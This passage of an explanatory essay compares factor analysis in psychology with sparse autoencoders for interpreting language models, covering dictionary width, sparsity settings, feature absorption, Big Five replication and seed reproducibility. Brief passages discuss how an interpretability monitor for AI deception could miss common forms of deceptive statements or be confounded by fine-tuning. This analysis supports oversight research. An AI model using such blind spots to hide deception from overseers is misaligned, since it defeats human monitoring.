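| Thickness | 1.06 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Width | 0.03 | 1.02 | −0.12 | 0.00 |
| Length | −0.05 | −0.08 | 1.06 | 0.00 |
| Surface area | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.24 | −0.02 |
| Volume | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.03 |
| Weight | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Total edge length | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.46 | −0.02 |
| Cross-sectional area | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
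| Internal diagonal | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.69 | −0.01 |
| Density | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 1.00 |
| Cost per pound | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.75 |

(Loadings can exceed 1 when factors correlate.) Thickness, width and length now each have a factor. Swift's cutoff, which left out small loadings, had hidden that total edge length, four times the sum of the three dimensions, loads about equally on all three factors. The correlations among the factors range from 0.42 to 0.65, so Swift's assumption that they were independent was badly wrong.

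This is a convincing reply to the claim that factor analysis must fail on such data. Still, the repaired analysis found four factors rather than five. When Preacher and MacCallum tried a fifth, it had only modest loadings on volume, weight and the two areas, and it didn't separate cost from density because the data lacked the measurements needed to tell them apart.

### Number of factors and dictionary width

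A component's eigenvalue is its variance in units of one measurement's variance. The largest eigenvalues of Tucker's matrix are 6.87, 1.98, 1.10, 0.53 and 0.31. Swift's rule was to keep the components with eigenvalues above 1, which gives three. But the eigenvalues of a correlation matrix always average 1, so some will exceed 1 even if the data are pure noise.

Parallel analysis is a better rule. It keeps only factors whose eigenvalues are larger than those of random data with the same number of rows and columns. For the boxes it gives four factors, as does looking for the last sharp drop in a plot of the eigenvalues. The older rule can also keep too many factors. In a set of 24 ability tests that 145 Illinois pupils took in the 1930s, the fifth eigenvalue was 1.014, so the older rule keeps five factors, while parallel analysis keeps four.

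With SAEs, the corresponding choice is the width of the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with widths from 768 to 98,304 latents. Reconstruction error fell each time they doubled the width, from 2.72 to 1.14 overall, with no sharp break to suggest where to stop.

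Width also affects what the latents mean. In feature splitting, a broad latent in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for text in base64, a way of encoding data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three base64 latents, one each for letters, digits and encoded text.

A larger dictionary can capture information that a smaller one misses, as well as splitting the smaller one's latents into finer ones, so an analyst who changes the dictionary's width changes more than the level of detail. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, which they call stitching. They classed a latent as novel if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel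 compared with the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest directions in the smallest dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. Adding novel latents to a smaller dictionary generally reduced its error, so they supplied information it had been missing.

Other latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in the smaller one, which suggests that they were combinations. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, uses two of them to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each coloured shape, uses only one, so it is sparser, but it has no latent for "blue".

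Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary, as if each direction were an activation. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, used about four per direction, and explained 55 percent of the variance in the directions. It broke the first SAE's latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the matching latent out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

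That test was fairly easy, because the four wrong answers were random latents and a rough match of topic would often be enough to pick the right one. Almost half of the variance also remained unexplained. But the results are strong evidence that no single width gives a complete list of indivisible features, at least for GPT-2 and dictionaries of this size. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that works best for the task, which requires the analyst to have a task in mind.

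### Correlated features and the number of active latents

Swift distorted his factors by requiring them to be uncorrelated. An SAE has no such requirement, but correlated features cause problems if the analyst sets L0, the average number of active latents per token, too low. Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, as if any low value were acceptable.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that there is a correct L0 and that most SAEs are below it. In their smallest experiment, five known features are each present on 40 percent of inputs, so two are present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned the features exactly. They started another SAE with the correct dictionary but an L0 of 1.8, and training moved it away from that dictionary. When one feature was correlated with the other four, the latents for those four took on part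 of its direction, with a positive sign if the correlation was positive and a negative sign if it was negative.

This happens because an SAE with too few active latents has to leave something out. If tennis and Wimbledon often occur together and only one latent can be active, a direction that contains some of each has a smaller average error than either one alone. In a larger experiment, with 50 features of which 11 were present on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with an L0 of 5. Its reconstruction error was 2.73, while the true dictionary's was 4.88 under the same limit, so an analyst choosing by reconstruction error would have rejected the true dictionary. They also prove that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the expected error.

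An L0 that is too high also produces mixed latents, but in the experiments it did less damage, and many latents remained correct. The direction in which L0 changes during training matters too. Training recovered the features when L0 started too high and was lowered to 11, but not when it started too low and was raised.

One proposed check for real models, where the true features are unknown, is the average absolute cosine between pairs of directions in the dictionary. Mixing features makes directions overlap, so this number should rise when L0 is wrong. In SAEs trained on two small open models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks also peaked at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

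The measure is better at ruling out bad L0 values than at finding the best one. For one Gemma layer, it was almost flat over a wide range. A single value is also unlikely to suit every latent. At an L0 of 750, some Gemma latents seemed purer than at 200, while others seemed more mixed.

### Rotation criteria and activation functions

Psychologists have many ways to choose a rotation besides varimax. As Liu, Wallin and colleagues (2025), in *Rotation to Sparse Loadings Using Lp Losses and Related Inference Problems*, explain, rotation methods differ in whether they let factors correlate and in how they measure sparsity. Their own criterion minimises

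Q = Σⱼ Σₖ |λⱼₖ|ᵖ

where λⱼₖ is the loading of test j on factor k and p is at most 1. With p = 1 this has the same form as an SAE's L1 penalty, but it applies to loadings rather than to latent strengths. In the earlier example with four tests, the verbal and mathematical factors have four loadings of 0.8, which gives Q = 3.2. The general and contrast factors have eight of about 0.57, which gives 4.5. With p = 0.5 the values are 3.6 and 6.0, so a smaller p favours the sparse solution more strongly. Liu (2025), in *Towards More Interpretable Factor Analysis*, reports that these criteria consistently beat classical rotations when the true loadings are sparse. An analyst still has to believe that they are.

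Liu and colleagues show that their method is the limit of a penalised estimate as the penalty's weight goes to zero, so sparsity only decides between solutions that fit equally well. In an SAE, the analyst enforces sparsity with a nonzero penalty weight or a hard limit, so training can produce a sparser solution that fits less well.

The activation function determines how the SAE enforces sparsity. BatchTopK keeps the largest latent values across a whole batch of tokens, and after training it uses a single threshold for all latents. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the two behaved similarly at low L0, but JumpReLU did much better on sparse probing at high L0. They suspect that separate thresholds help because latents differ in how often they should be active.

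### Absorption

A sparsity penalty can also produce wrong latents when reconstruction is perfect. Suppose a model has a general feature, "starts with S", and a specific feature, "the word *short*". Whenever the specific feature is present with strength 4, the general one is present with strength 3. Let g and s be their directions, at right angles and of length one. On the word "short" the activation is then

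h = 3g + 4s

A dictionary with one latent for each feature reconstructs h = 3g + 4s with strengths 3 and 4, for an L1 penalty of 7. If we replace the second latent's direction with (3g + 4s)/5, which also has length one, that latent reconstructs h alone, with a strength of √(3² + 4²) = 5 and a penalty of 5. The general latent still handles other words that start with S. The number of latents and the reconstruction are the same, but the loss is lower. Merging also helps a TopK autoencoder, which then needs only one active latent instead of two.

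The encoder can do this easily by computing g·h − 0.75 s·h for the general latent, which gives 3 for an S word without the specific feature and 3 − 3 = 0 for "short". The general latent therefore does not activate on "short", even though the feature it seems to track is present. If the general feature had strength 6 instead, the merged latent would account for half of it and the general latent would activate at only 3.

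Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect in *A is for Absorption*. They began with four known features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When they changed one feature (the specific one) so that it occurred only with another (the general one), the SAE merged the two directions, and the general feature's latent did not activate when the specific feature was present.

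They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, using the task of naming a word's first letter and Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. One latent seemed to be a clear detector for words starting with S, but it did not activate on "short". A latent for variants of that word activated instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction of a probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's cosine. But its activation on "short" was about five times as strong as the main latent's usual activation, so it contributed about as much of the S direction as the main latent usually did.

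Chanin and colleagues also tested whether the model used this information. Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After they removed the S direction from the latent, setting the latent to zero had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the model relied on the absorbed S direction.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Alibaba's Qwen2 0.5B. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. On average, no SAE's best latents matched the probes at detecting first letters. Latents in SAEs with a low L0 tended to be right when active but missed many cases, while those in SAEs with a high L0 tended to catch more cases but were wrong more often. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it ignores cases where the general latent is weakened but still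 active.

The evidence comes from one spelling task in small models. But the derivation applies to any general feature with common special cases, which could include deception. A latent for deceptive statements might fail to activate on the kinds of deception common enough in the training text to have their own latents. An overseer who inspected only the examples that activated the latent most strongly wouldn't notice these failures.

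The best value of L0 isn't settled either. In this work, the cleanest single latents for first letters came from dictionaries with an L0 between 25 and 100, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later found that an L0 of 200 was best for sparse probing. Their probes could combine 16 latents, so other latents could cover cases that a general latent missed. The best L0 may therefore depend on whether the overseer wants to read one latent or several.

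### Nested dictionaries or larger ones

Bart Bussmann and colleagues proposed one remedy in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contains a series of dictionaries of increasing size. The smallest might consist of the first 1,000 latents, the next of the first 4,000, and so on. Each must reconstruct the activation without help from later latents. In the formula that *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) gives, the reconstruction from the first m latents is

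ĥ⁽ᵐ⁾ = z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ + b

and training adds up the errors for all the sizes.

This penalizes absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary has the latent for "starts with S" but not the one for "short". If the "starts with S" latent is inactive on the word "short", that dictionary's squared error is 3² + 4² = 25. If the latent is active with strength 3, the error is 16. Training therefore favors keeping this latent active on every word that starts with S.

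*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs tend to be best or nearly best at sparse probing, removing targeted concepts and removing spurious correlations. But it adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful latents in different training runs or at different sparsity levels. Nesting may also distort general latents, because the smallest dictionary is narrow, and a narrow dictionary reduces its error by shifting a general latent's direction towards its most common special cases.

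In their 2026 theory of atomic features, Peng and colleagues suggest that ordinary SAEs may not need nesting if they are large enough and have enough active latents. If a dictionary has room for only one latent for a family of related features, that latent mostly represents the general feature. In a somewhat larger dictionary, each special case gets a latent that merges it with the general feature, so no latent covers the whole family. A dictionary with room for every feature should again have a latent for the general one.

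Dictionary size affected how often a latent for inputs starting with the letter "a" was active on inputs starting with "ab". The test used activations from Google's Gemini Embedding 2, a model that turns a whole text into one list of numbers. In a dictionary of 512 latents, the "a" latent was active on 96 percent of inputs starting with "ab". With 2,048 latents this fell to 24 percent, and a separate latent that mixed "ab" with "a" was active on 87 percent. With 131,072 latents the "a" latent was active on 95 percent.

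The number of active latents also differed between these dictionaries, from 32 in the smaller ones to 128 in the largest. When Peng and colleagues raised the number in the smaller dictionaries to match the largest, the dip disappeared. So feature splitting may come mainly from having too few active latents (too low an L0) rather than from width, which fits the results of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. Peng and colleagues predict that the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet were also too sparse.

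It is too early to assume that this holds for language models in general and that researchers can therefore correct absorption by changing settings. Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models, which produce one activation for each text, and suggest testing the internal activations of language models next. Their theory also guarantees recovery only for features that are common relative to all the features that don't fit in the dictionary, so a rare general feature could remain split even in a very large dictionary.

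### Test items and training text

A factor analysis can only find what its measurements have in common, so an analyst can create a factor by asking nearly the same question several times. Suppose an anxiety questionnaire includes five versions of "I worry about being late". The answers will correlate strongly, and the analysis will return a factor for worry about lateness. The psychologist Raymond Cattell called such a factor a bloated specific, because the repetition inflates variation specific to one question until it looks like a broad trait.

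This could easily have happened with the boxes. In the corrected solution, cost per pound has a loading of 0.75, which leaves 1 − 0.75² = 0.44 of its variance unexplained. If the staff had also recorded cost per kilogram, the two columns would have shared all of this unexplained variance, for a total of 0.88 of one measurement's variance. The weakest of the four factors accounts for 0.52, so cost would probably have had its own factor. That factor would have reflected a real quantity, whereas one created by repeating a question in the questionnaire would reflect only the author's choice to repeat it. An analyst can't distinguish these cases from the correlations alone.

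Researchers who train an SAE choose the rows of their data by selecting the training text, while the model fixes the columns, which are the coordinates of an activation. Each token counts equally in the loss, so a licence notice that appears a million times has a million times the influence of one that appears once. Near-duplicate passages may therefore produce their own latents, much as near-duplicate questions produce their own factors in factor analysis.

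Peng and colleagues measured the effect of the text by training SAE dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five selections of data, including one made up of datasets built from Wikipedia and another that excluded them. Between 26 and 59 percent of the directions in one dictionary matched a direction in another with a cosine of at least 0.7, compared with a median of 1 percent for principal components. So SAEs depend much less on the data than principal components do. Some of the SAE directions without a match may be due to random variation between training runs rather than to the text.

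More common features were more likely to match, so an analyst who wants a latent for deception could add training conversations in which a model deceives someone. But the analyst would have to decide before training that deception matters and which conversations count as examples of it.

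## Which factor structures in psychology have replicated?

If the choice of training text or dictionary width changes what an SAE finds, researchers need a way to tell lasting results from products of a single analysis. Psychologists had the same problem with personality questionnaires. Since the 1940s, they have checked factors by having other analysts rework the same data, giving the same questions to other people, or changing the questions. Raymond Cattell and others using similar methods mostly found his sixteen personality factors again when they studied new people. But analysts who reworked Cattell's early data found about five. Those five, now called the Big Five, have recurred in dozens of countries, though not in every population or with every set of questions.

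### How to tell whether two factors match

Names are a poor guide, since two analysts may give the same name to different sets of loadings. Ledyard Tucker, whose correlation matrix Preacher and MacCallum used for the metal boxes, compared the loadings themselves. If xⱼ is the loading of question j on a factor in one study and yⱼ is its loading in another, Tucker's congruence coefficient is

φ = Σⱼ xⱼyⱼ / √(Σⱼ xⱼ² × Σⱼ yⱼ²)

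The congruence between two factors is the cosine of the angle between their loading vectors (MacCallum, Widaman and colleagues, 1999, *Sample Size in Factor Analysis*). Suppose a verbal factor has loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0, 0 and 0 on six tests in one school, and 0.7, 0.6, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 on the same tests in another. The congruence between the two schools' factors is 0.97.

Psychologists usually treat two factors as fairly similar if their Tucker's congruence coefficient is between 0.85 and 0.94, and as equal if it is above 0.95. These limits come from practising factor analysts' judgments about which factors looked alike. Tucker called values of at least 0.92 good, 0.82 to 0.92 borderline, 0.68 to 0.82 poor and anything lower terrible. *A Modified Tucker’s Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* describes the cut-offs as mostly rules of thumb. Significance tests don't help much,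 because values below 0.80 can be statistically significant even for factors that researchers know to be different.

The congruence coefficient can also overstate agreement. A general factor that loads 0.6 on all six tests has a congruence of 0.87 with a factor that loads 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on three tests and 0.2 on the other three. The value is high mainly because all the loadings are positive. Researchers also usually apply a Procrustes rotation first, which rotates the new factors to fit the old ones as closely as possible. This is reasonable because the original axes may be arbitrary, but it makes some agreement inevitable, especially with few questions and many factors.

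Leask and colleagues, and later Peng and colleagues, used the same cosine to match latents, with a threshold of 0.7, which Tucker would have called poor. But two latents are much less likely than two factors to reach 0.7 by chance. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, which is 0.26 for a questionnaire with 15 questions and 0.04 for the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 Small. A match at 0.7 is therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence, but the two directions are still about 45 degrees apart, so a researcher shouldn't assume that they mean the same thing.

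### Cattell's sixteen factors

In early work, Cattell found twelve factors in ratings of young men on 35 scales. In a follow-up with 133 male students, he found eleven factors and judged nine or ten of them identical to the earlier ones. A later questionnaire, the 16PF, has sixteen factors. The psychologist Donald Fiske used 22 of the 35 scales and found only five factors.

Tupes and Christal (1961), in *Recurrent Personality Factors Based on Trait Ratings*, tried to find out why. Johnson (2023) lists the explanations they considered: Fiske had used fewer scales, the two studies had different kinds of subjects or raters, or the two men had analysed their data differently. Tupes and Christal reanalysed both sets of data, along with new ratings of US Air Force personnel. The subjects ranged from airmen with only a high-school education to graduate students, and the raters from untrained people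 to experienced psychiatrists. Tupes and Christal found five fairly strong factors in every analysis. They called these surgency, agreeableness, dependability, emotional stability and culture. John Digman and Naomi Takemoto-Chock also found five factors in 1981, when they reanalysed six earlier studies.

Five factors emerged even from Cattell's own data, so Fiske's use of fewer scales can't fully explain the difference. The analyst's method must explain much of it. Cattell's additional factors may have been real but weak, but other analysts could not reliably find them.

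Cattell continued to defend the longer list. In *A Large Sample Cross-Check on 16 P.F. Primary Structure by Parcelled Factoring*, Cattell (1974) gave 184 questions from the 16PF to 780 adults. He added up the answers in small groups, or parcels, to get 46 variables, and found 20 factors, 19 of which he had found before. In *A cross-validation of primary personality structure in the 16 P.F*, Cattell (1994) repeated the procedure with 250 students and found 22 factors. The later article reports 21 factors for the 780 adults, not 20. The 1974 study had only about 2.3 parcels per factor, well short of the four measurements that Fabrigar and colleagues recommended.

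*An item factoring of 16pf-e* (1979) compared seven ways of rotating the factors, using answers from 449 rehabilitation clients. With a graphical rotation, 14 of Cattell's 16 factors emerged at a statistically significant level. But the share of loadings within 0.10 of zero, a common measure of simple structure, ranged from 14.3 to 80.8 percent depending on the method. The paper concludes that the choice of rotation is extremely important for replicating a structure from individual questions, which a sceptic would take as a reason to doubt the structure.

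Part of the dispute is about level of detail. Cattell's factors correlate with one another, so an analyst can factor them again and get a few broader ones, much as a small SAE dictionary has broad latents where a larger one has narrow ones. These broad factors seem quite stable. MacCallum and colleagues describe a 1981 study by Barrett and Kline, who had scores on the sixteen 16PF scales from 491 people. A subsample of 48 gave nearly the same factors as the full sample. However, sixteen scales are too few to support sixteen factors, so this result can't confirm that there are sixteen.

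### The Big Five and the choice of words

The five factors are now usually called extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (the opposite of emotional stability) and openness. They have replicated across many analysts and samples. Peabody and Goldberg (1989), in *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, chose 57 pairs of opposite traits to represent common English trait words. They found versions of the five factors in all seven datasets, with very strong agreement on the three largest.

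They also compared judgments about real people with judgments about how the traits are related in meaning, and found similar factors in both. One explanation is that people's ideas about traits are accurate. Another is that raters who barely know someone fill the gaps with assumptions, such as that a talkative person must also be cheerful. If so, the factors would partly describe the raters' assumptions, and could replicate in every sample of raters who share them.

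The largest successes came from translated questionnaires. In a 2005 study of 50 cultures, students rated people they knew well, and average congruence with the American factors was at least 0.90 in every culture except India, Morocco, Botswana and Nigeria.

Results vary more when researchers start from each language's own trait words instead of a translated questionnaire. For example, Italian studies with translated questionnaires found a neuroticism factor, while studies that started from Italian words did not. *Cross-Culturally Recurrent Personality Factors* (2005) draws on six European studies that started from trait words. Conscientiousness replicated, but extraversion and agreeableness often split in two, and emotional stability and intellect (the counterpart of openness in these studies) often did not form coherent factors. A translated questionnaire keeps the original choice of questions,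 so success in 46 cultures is strong evidence about those questions but weaker evidence about personality in general.

A broader selection of words can also add a factor. *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies* (Saucier, 2009) compared studies in Chinese, English, Filipino, Greek, Hebrew, Spanish and Turkish that had used wider selections of words than usual. Six factors recurred, and an existing six-factor model captured their content better than the Big Five. The additional factor in HEXACO, the best-known six-factor model, is honesty and humility. So a psychologist who wanted to measure dishonesty might have found no separate factor for it in the Big Five, even though the Big Five had replicated many times.

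### The Tsimane

Most Big Five samples have consisted of literate people, often students. In *How Universal Is the Big Five*, Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues (2013) tested the Tsimane, who live by foraging and small-scale farming in lowland Bolivia. Because only about a quarter of Tsimane adults can read, a bilingual Tsimane researcher read 43 questions aloud to 632 adults and used drawings to explain the five-point answer scale. The team had translated the questions into Tsimane and checked them by translating them back into Spanish. They dropped a question about having an active imagination because they found no wording that people understood consistently.

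They then rotated the results towards the factors found in 2,793 American students. Average congruence was only 0.62, and no single factor exceeded 0.68. The eight neuroticism questions had low internal consistency, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.31 compared with a usual minimum of 0.70. The five factors also fit the data poorly in a confirmatory test.

Gurven and colleagues checked several alternative explanations:

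| Tsimane sample | Average congruence with US factors |
|---|---|
| All self-reports | 0.62 |
| People with some schooling | 0.58 |
| People without schooling | 0.63 |
| Spanish speakers | 0.56 |
| Corrected for a tendency to agree | 0.60 |
| Without reverse-scored questions | 0.76 |
| Ratings of 430 people by their spouses | 0.56 |

Agreement with a reverse-scored question counts against the trait, as with "is shy" for extraversion. Removing these questions helped most, but the result was still well below 0.90. Schooling made no clear difference, although people with some schooling lived in the same villages and in much the same way as those without it.

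Gurven and colleagues proposed two factors instead: prosociality, which combines questions such as "is talkative", "forgiving" and "original", and industriousness, which includes "energetic", "thorough" and "perseveres". Both appeared in self-reports and spouse reports, with congruences of 0.89 and 0.91. This two-factor result is less secure than the failure to find the Big Five. The analysis used principal components, varimax and the rule of keeping eigenvalues above 1, the same choices that misled Tom Swift, and that rule gave 11 components. The plot of eigenvalues for the self-reports suggested one factor rather than two. *How Universal Is the General Factor of Personality* later reported a single general factor among the Tsimane. The failure to find the Big Five depends less on these choices, because a Procrustes rotation aligns the factors with the expected ones as closely as possible.

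Some questions seem to have meant something different to the Tsimane. "Talkative" and "reserved" normally load on extraversion with opposite signs, but among the Tsimane both loaded positively on the first factor, at 0.63 and 0.64. Gurven and colleagues think that people took "reserved" to mean not boastful. The Tsimane admire people who speak confidently but modestly, so the two traits fit together.

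### The same countries, surveyed in two ways

A factor structure may fail to replicate because of how researchers collected the answers, rather than who gave them. *Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations* (Laajaj, Macours and colleagues, 2019) compared 29 surveys of 94,751 people in 23 low- and middle-income countries with answers from 198,356 people in 14 of those countries who had taken a personality test online. ("WEIRD" stands for western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Most comparisons used the same 15 questions, three for each trait.

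Average congruence with American data was 0.73 in the surveys and 0.90 on the website. Every question loaded most strongly on its intended trait in only two of 23 survey datasets, compared with 10 of the 14 website datasets. Culture therefore can't easily explain the whole failure. But website visitors had chosen to take a personality test, and 81 percent of them had been to college, compared with 25 percent in the main group of surveys. When Laajaj and colleagues kept only the survey respondents with a college education, congruence stayed at 0.73, so education alone doesn't explain the gap. Motivation and the interview itself remain possible causes.

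A habit of agreeing with whatever the interviewer asks can distort factors. Suppose each answer is

x = ±λf + a + ε

where f is the trait, the sign depends on how the question is worded, and a is the respondent's tendency to agree, with variance σ². Two questions worded in the same direction then have a covariance of λ² + σ², and two worded in opposite directions have −λ² + σ². Questions about unrelated traits have a covariance of σ² instead of zero. If λ is 0.5 and σ² is 0.1, these are 0.35, −0.15 and 0.10. Factor analysis can pick up this shared covariance as another factor, which reflects a style of answering.

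Laajaj and colleagues corrected for this by using questions with opposite meanings to estimate each person's tendency to agree. Before the correction, a question was negatively correlated with others meant to measure the same trait in 17 cases, and afterwards in only one. The low congruence of 0.73 is from the corrected data, so the tendency to agree can't be the only problem.

Interviewers also affected the answers. On average, the interviewer's identity explained 5.3 percent of the variation, and up to 25 percent in some regions. Where the researchers had assigned interviewers at random, the figure was still 9 percent in Kenya and 3 percent in Colombia, so the effect probably wasn't just due to different interviewers meeting different kinds of people. In another experiment, 330 Colombian farmers either answered an interviewer or filled in the questions on paper. The factor structure was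 slightly clearer on paper, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

These distortions could mislead anyone who used the scores. Conscientiousness often predicts income in American studies, but it was not a significant predictor in 10 of the 14 countries where Laajaj and colleagues tested it. It is at least as likely that the questions weren't measuring conscientiousness in those 10 countries as that being organised doesn't raise income there, but an economist who trusted the scores might conclude the second.

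### When a scale changes over time

Even if a questionnaire has the same factors in two groups, a given score may not mean the same thing in both. Psychologists call a scale measurement invariant if the relation between answers and factors is the same across groups or occasions. Adding an average answer τ for each question to the factor model gives

x = τ + Λf + ε

Researchers usually test invariance in steps, each adding a requirement to the ones before:

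- Configural invariance: the same questions load on the same factors.
- Metric invariance: the loadings in Λ are equal.
- Scalar invariance: the averages in τ are equal too, so people at the same level of the factor give the same answers on average.
- Strict invariance: the variance of ε is also equal for each question.

Comparing averages requires the scalar step. Suppose treatment leads patients to interpret the nine questions on a depression scale, each scored from 0 to 3, more strictly. If they now answer 0.3 points lower on average on each question at the same level of depression, their total falls by 2.7 points without any improvement. An overseer who compares a latent's average strength before and after fine-tuning has a similar problem, because fine-tuning might change how the model represents the property rather than how often the property is present.

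In 2016 Eiko Fried and colleagues tested several common depression scales at two points in time to see whether each measured a single factor and was invariant over time. None of the scales passed either test. Clinicians normally add up the answers and read a lower total as less depression, which assumes both properties.

Some scales keep the same structure when people take them repeatedly. Among patients of a UK mental health service, the nine-question PHQ-9 had strict invariance over ten therapy sessions, although it measured at least two closely related factors. In a trial of another psychiatric questionnaire, the same two-factor structure fitted best throughout. Invariance was strict from the start of treatment onwards, but only configural invariance held when researchers included the assessment from before treatment. This may be because people answer differently the first time, when they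 are new to the questions or seeking help. The weaker result matters because clinicians usually most want to measure the change from before treatment to after it.

### Good indicators and enough people

Random variation between samples can also prevent a factor from replicating. MacCallum and colleagues measured this effect in 3,600 simulated samples with known factors. They varied the number of people, the number of tests per factor and the tests' communality, which is the share of a test's variance that the factors explain.

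High communality helps because it reduces the effect of chance correlations between the parts specific to each test. The factor model takes these parts to be uncorrelated, but in a sample of N people they will have chance correlations of about 1/√N, or 0.13 for 60 people. With a communality of 0.7, the specific part is 0.3 of the variance, so a typical chance correlation adds about 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.04 to the correlation between two tests. With a communality of 0.3, it adds 0.09. Reducing that to 0.04 would take about 330 people, and the true correlations would still be weaker.

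The simulations confirmed this. Communality had the largest effect on how well an analysis recovered the true factors, accounting for 41 percent of the variance in congruence, compared with 15 percent for sample size and 11 percent for the numbers of tests and factors. In the hardest condition, with 60 people, 20 tests of low communality and seven factors, only 4.1 percent of the samples gave a usable solution at all. MacCallum and colleagues offer rough guidelines instead of a fixed minimum sample:

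| Communality | Tests and factors | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.6 | Well-determined factors | Can be below 100 |
| About 0.5 | Well-determined factors | 100 to 200 |
| Mostly below 0.5 | Few factors, six or seven tests each | Well over 100 |
| Mostly below 0.5 | Few factors, three or four tests each | At least 300 |
| Mostly below 0.5 | Many factors, few tests each | Well over 500 |

This helps explain why broad factors tend to replicate better than narrow ones, because more questions bear on each broad factor. An analyst can't use this result to determine how many factors there are, because the simulations always used the correct number. They also assumed that the factor model was exactly right.

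A larger sample can't correct biased answers either. In the surveys that Laajaj and colleagues analysed, questions about the same trait had an average correlation of only 0.22, which implies a communality of roughly 0.2. With only three questions for each trait, each survey needed at least several hundred people by these guidelines, and the average survey had about 2,400. Sampling error was therefore probably not the main problem, and interviewing more people in the same way would mostly have estimated the wrong structure more precisely.

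For SAEs, changing the architecture or its settings is roughly like changing the analyst, using other text is like changing the people, and using another layer or model is like changing the questions. A dictionary could pass any one of these tests and fail the others. SAEs also need a more basic test, which is retraining with a new seed, because that alone can change the latents, as it did for Pythia. Factor analysts seldom need such a test because the same program normally gives the same loadings when run twice on the same table.

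## Do dictionary latents come back when training is repeated?

If a latent reflects something in the model rather than an accident of one training run, it should usually come back when researchers retrain the SAE with only the seed changed. Many latents do, but in one dictionary of about 131,000 latents, only 30 percent did.

### Matching two dictionaries

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one dictionary may correspond to latent 3,000 in another, or to none. To match them, researchers compute the cosine similarity between every latent direction in the first dictionary and every one in the second. The simplest rule, maximum cosine similarity, pairs each latent with the most similar latent in the other dictionary, even if several latents share the same match. Hungarian matching finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity.

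Suppose two small dictionaries have these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Under the first rule, A1 and A2 both match B1. Hungarian matching pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because 0.60 + 0.90 is more than 0.95 + 0.20. If a match requires a cosine of at least 0.7, the first rule gives two matches and Hungarian matching gives one. In practice, the two rules usually agree. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the sets of latents matched under each rule overlapped by about 98 percent.

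The usual threshold for matching latents, a cosine similarity of 0.7, would be low for matching factors in psychology, but latents are very unlikely to reach it by chance. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given latent would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with it.

This calculation assumes that the directions are centred on zero. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, grouped activations from Pythia-160M into clusters and found a mean cosine of 0.36 between the clusters' averages. Subtracting the overall average activation reduced it to almost zero. Without this correction, directions can look alike for the same reason that two factors with only positive loadings do.

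The earlier example with four tests shows how loose a match at 0.7 can be. The verbal factor has a cosine of 0.71 with the general factor, and the mathematical factor has the same cosine with the contrast factor. By the 0.7 rule, the two analysts found the same factors, although they would describe the students quite differently.

Matched latents with higher cosines tend to have more similar meanings. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, asked a language model to rate the similarity of matched latents' descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. The top group includes nearly identical directions, so its average is weak evidence about pairs close to 0.7.

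### How many latents return

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They matched the encoder and decoder directions separately, and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings chose the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this strict rule, 42 percent of the latents were shared.

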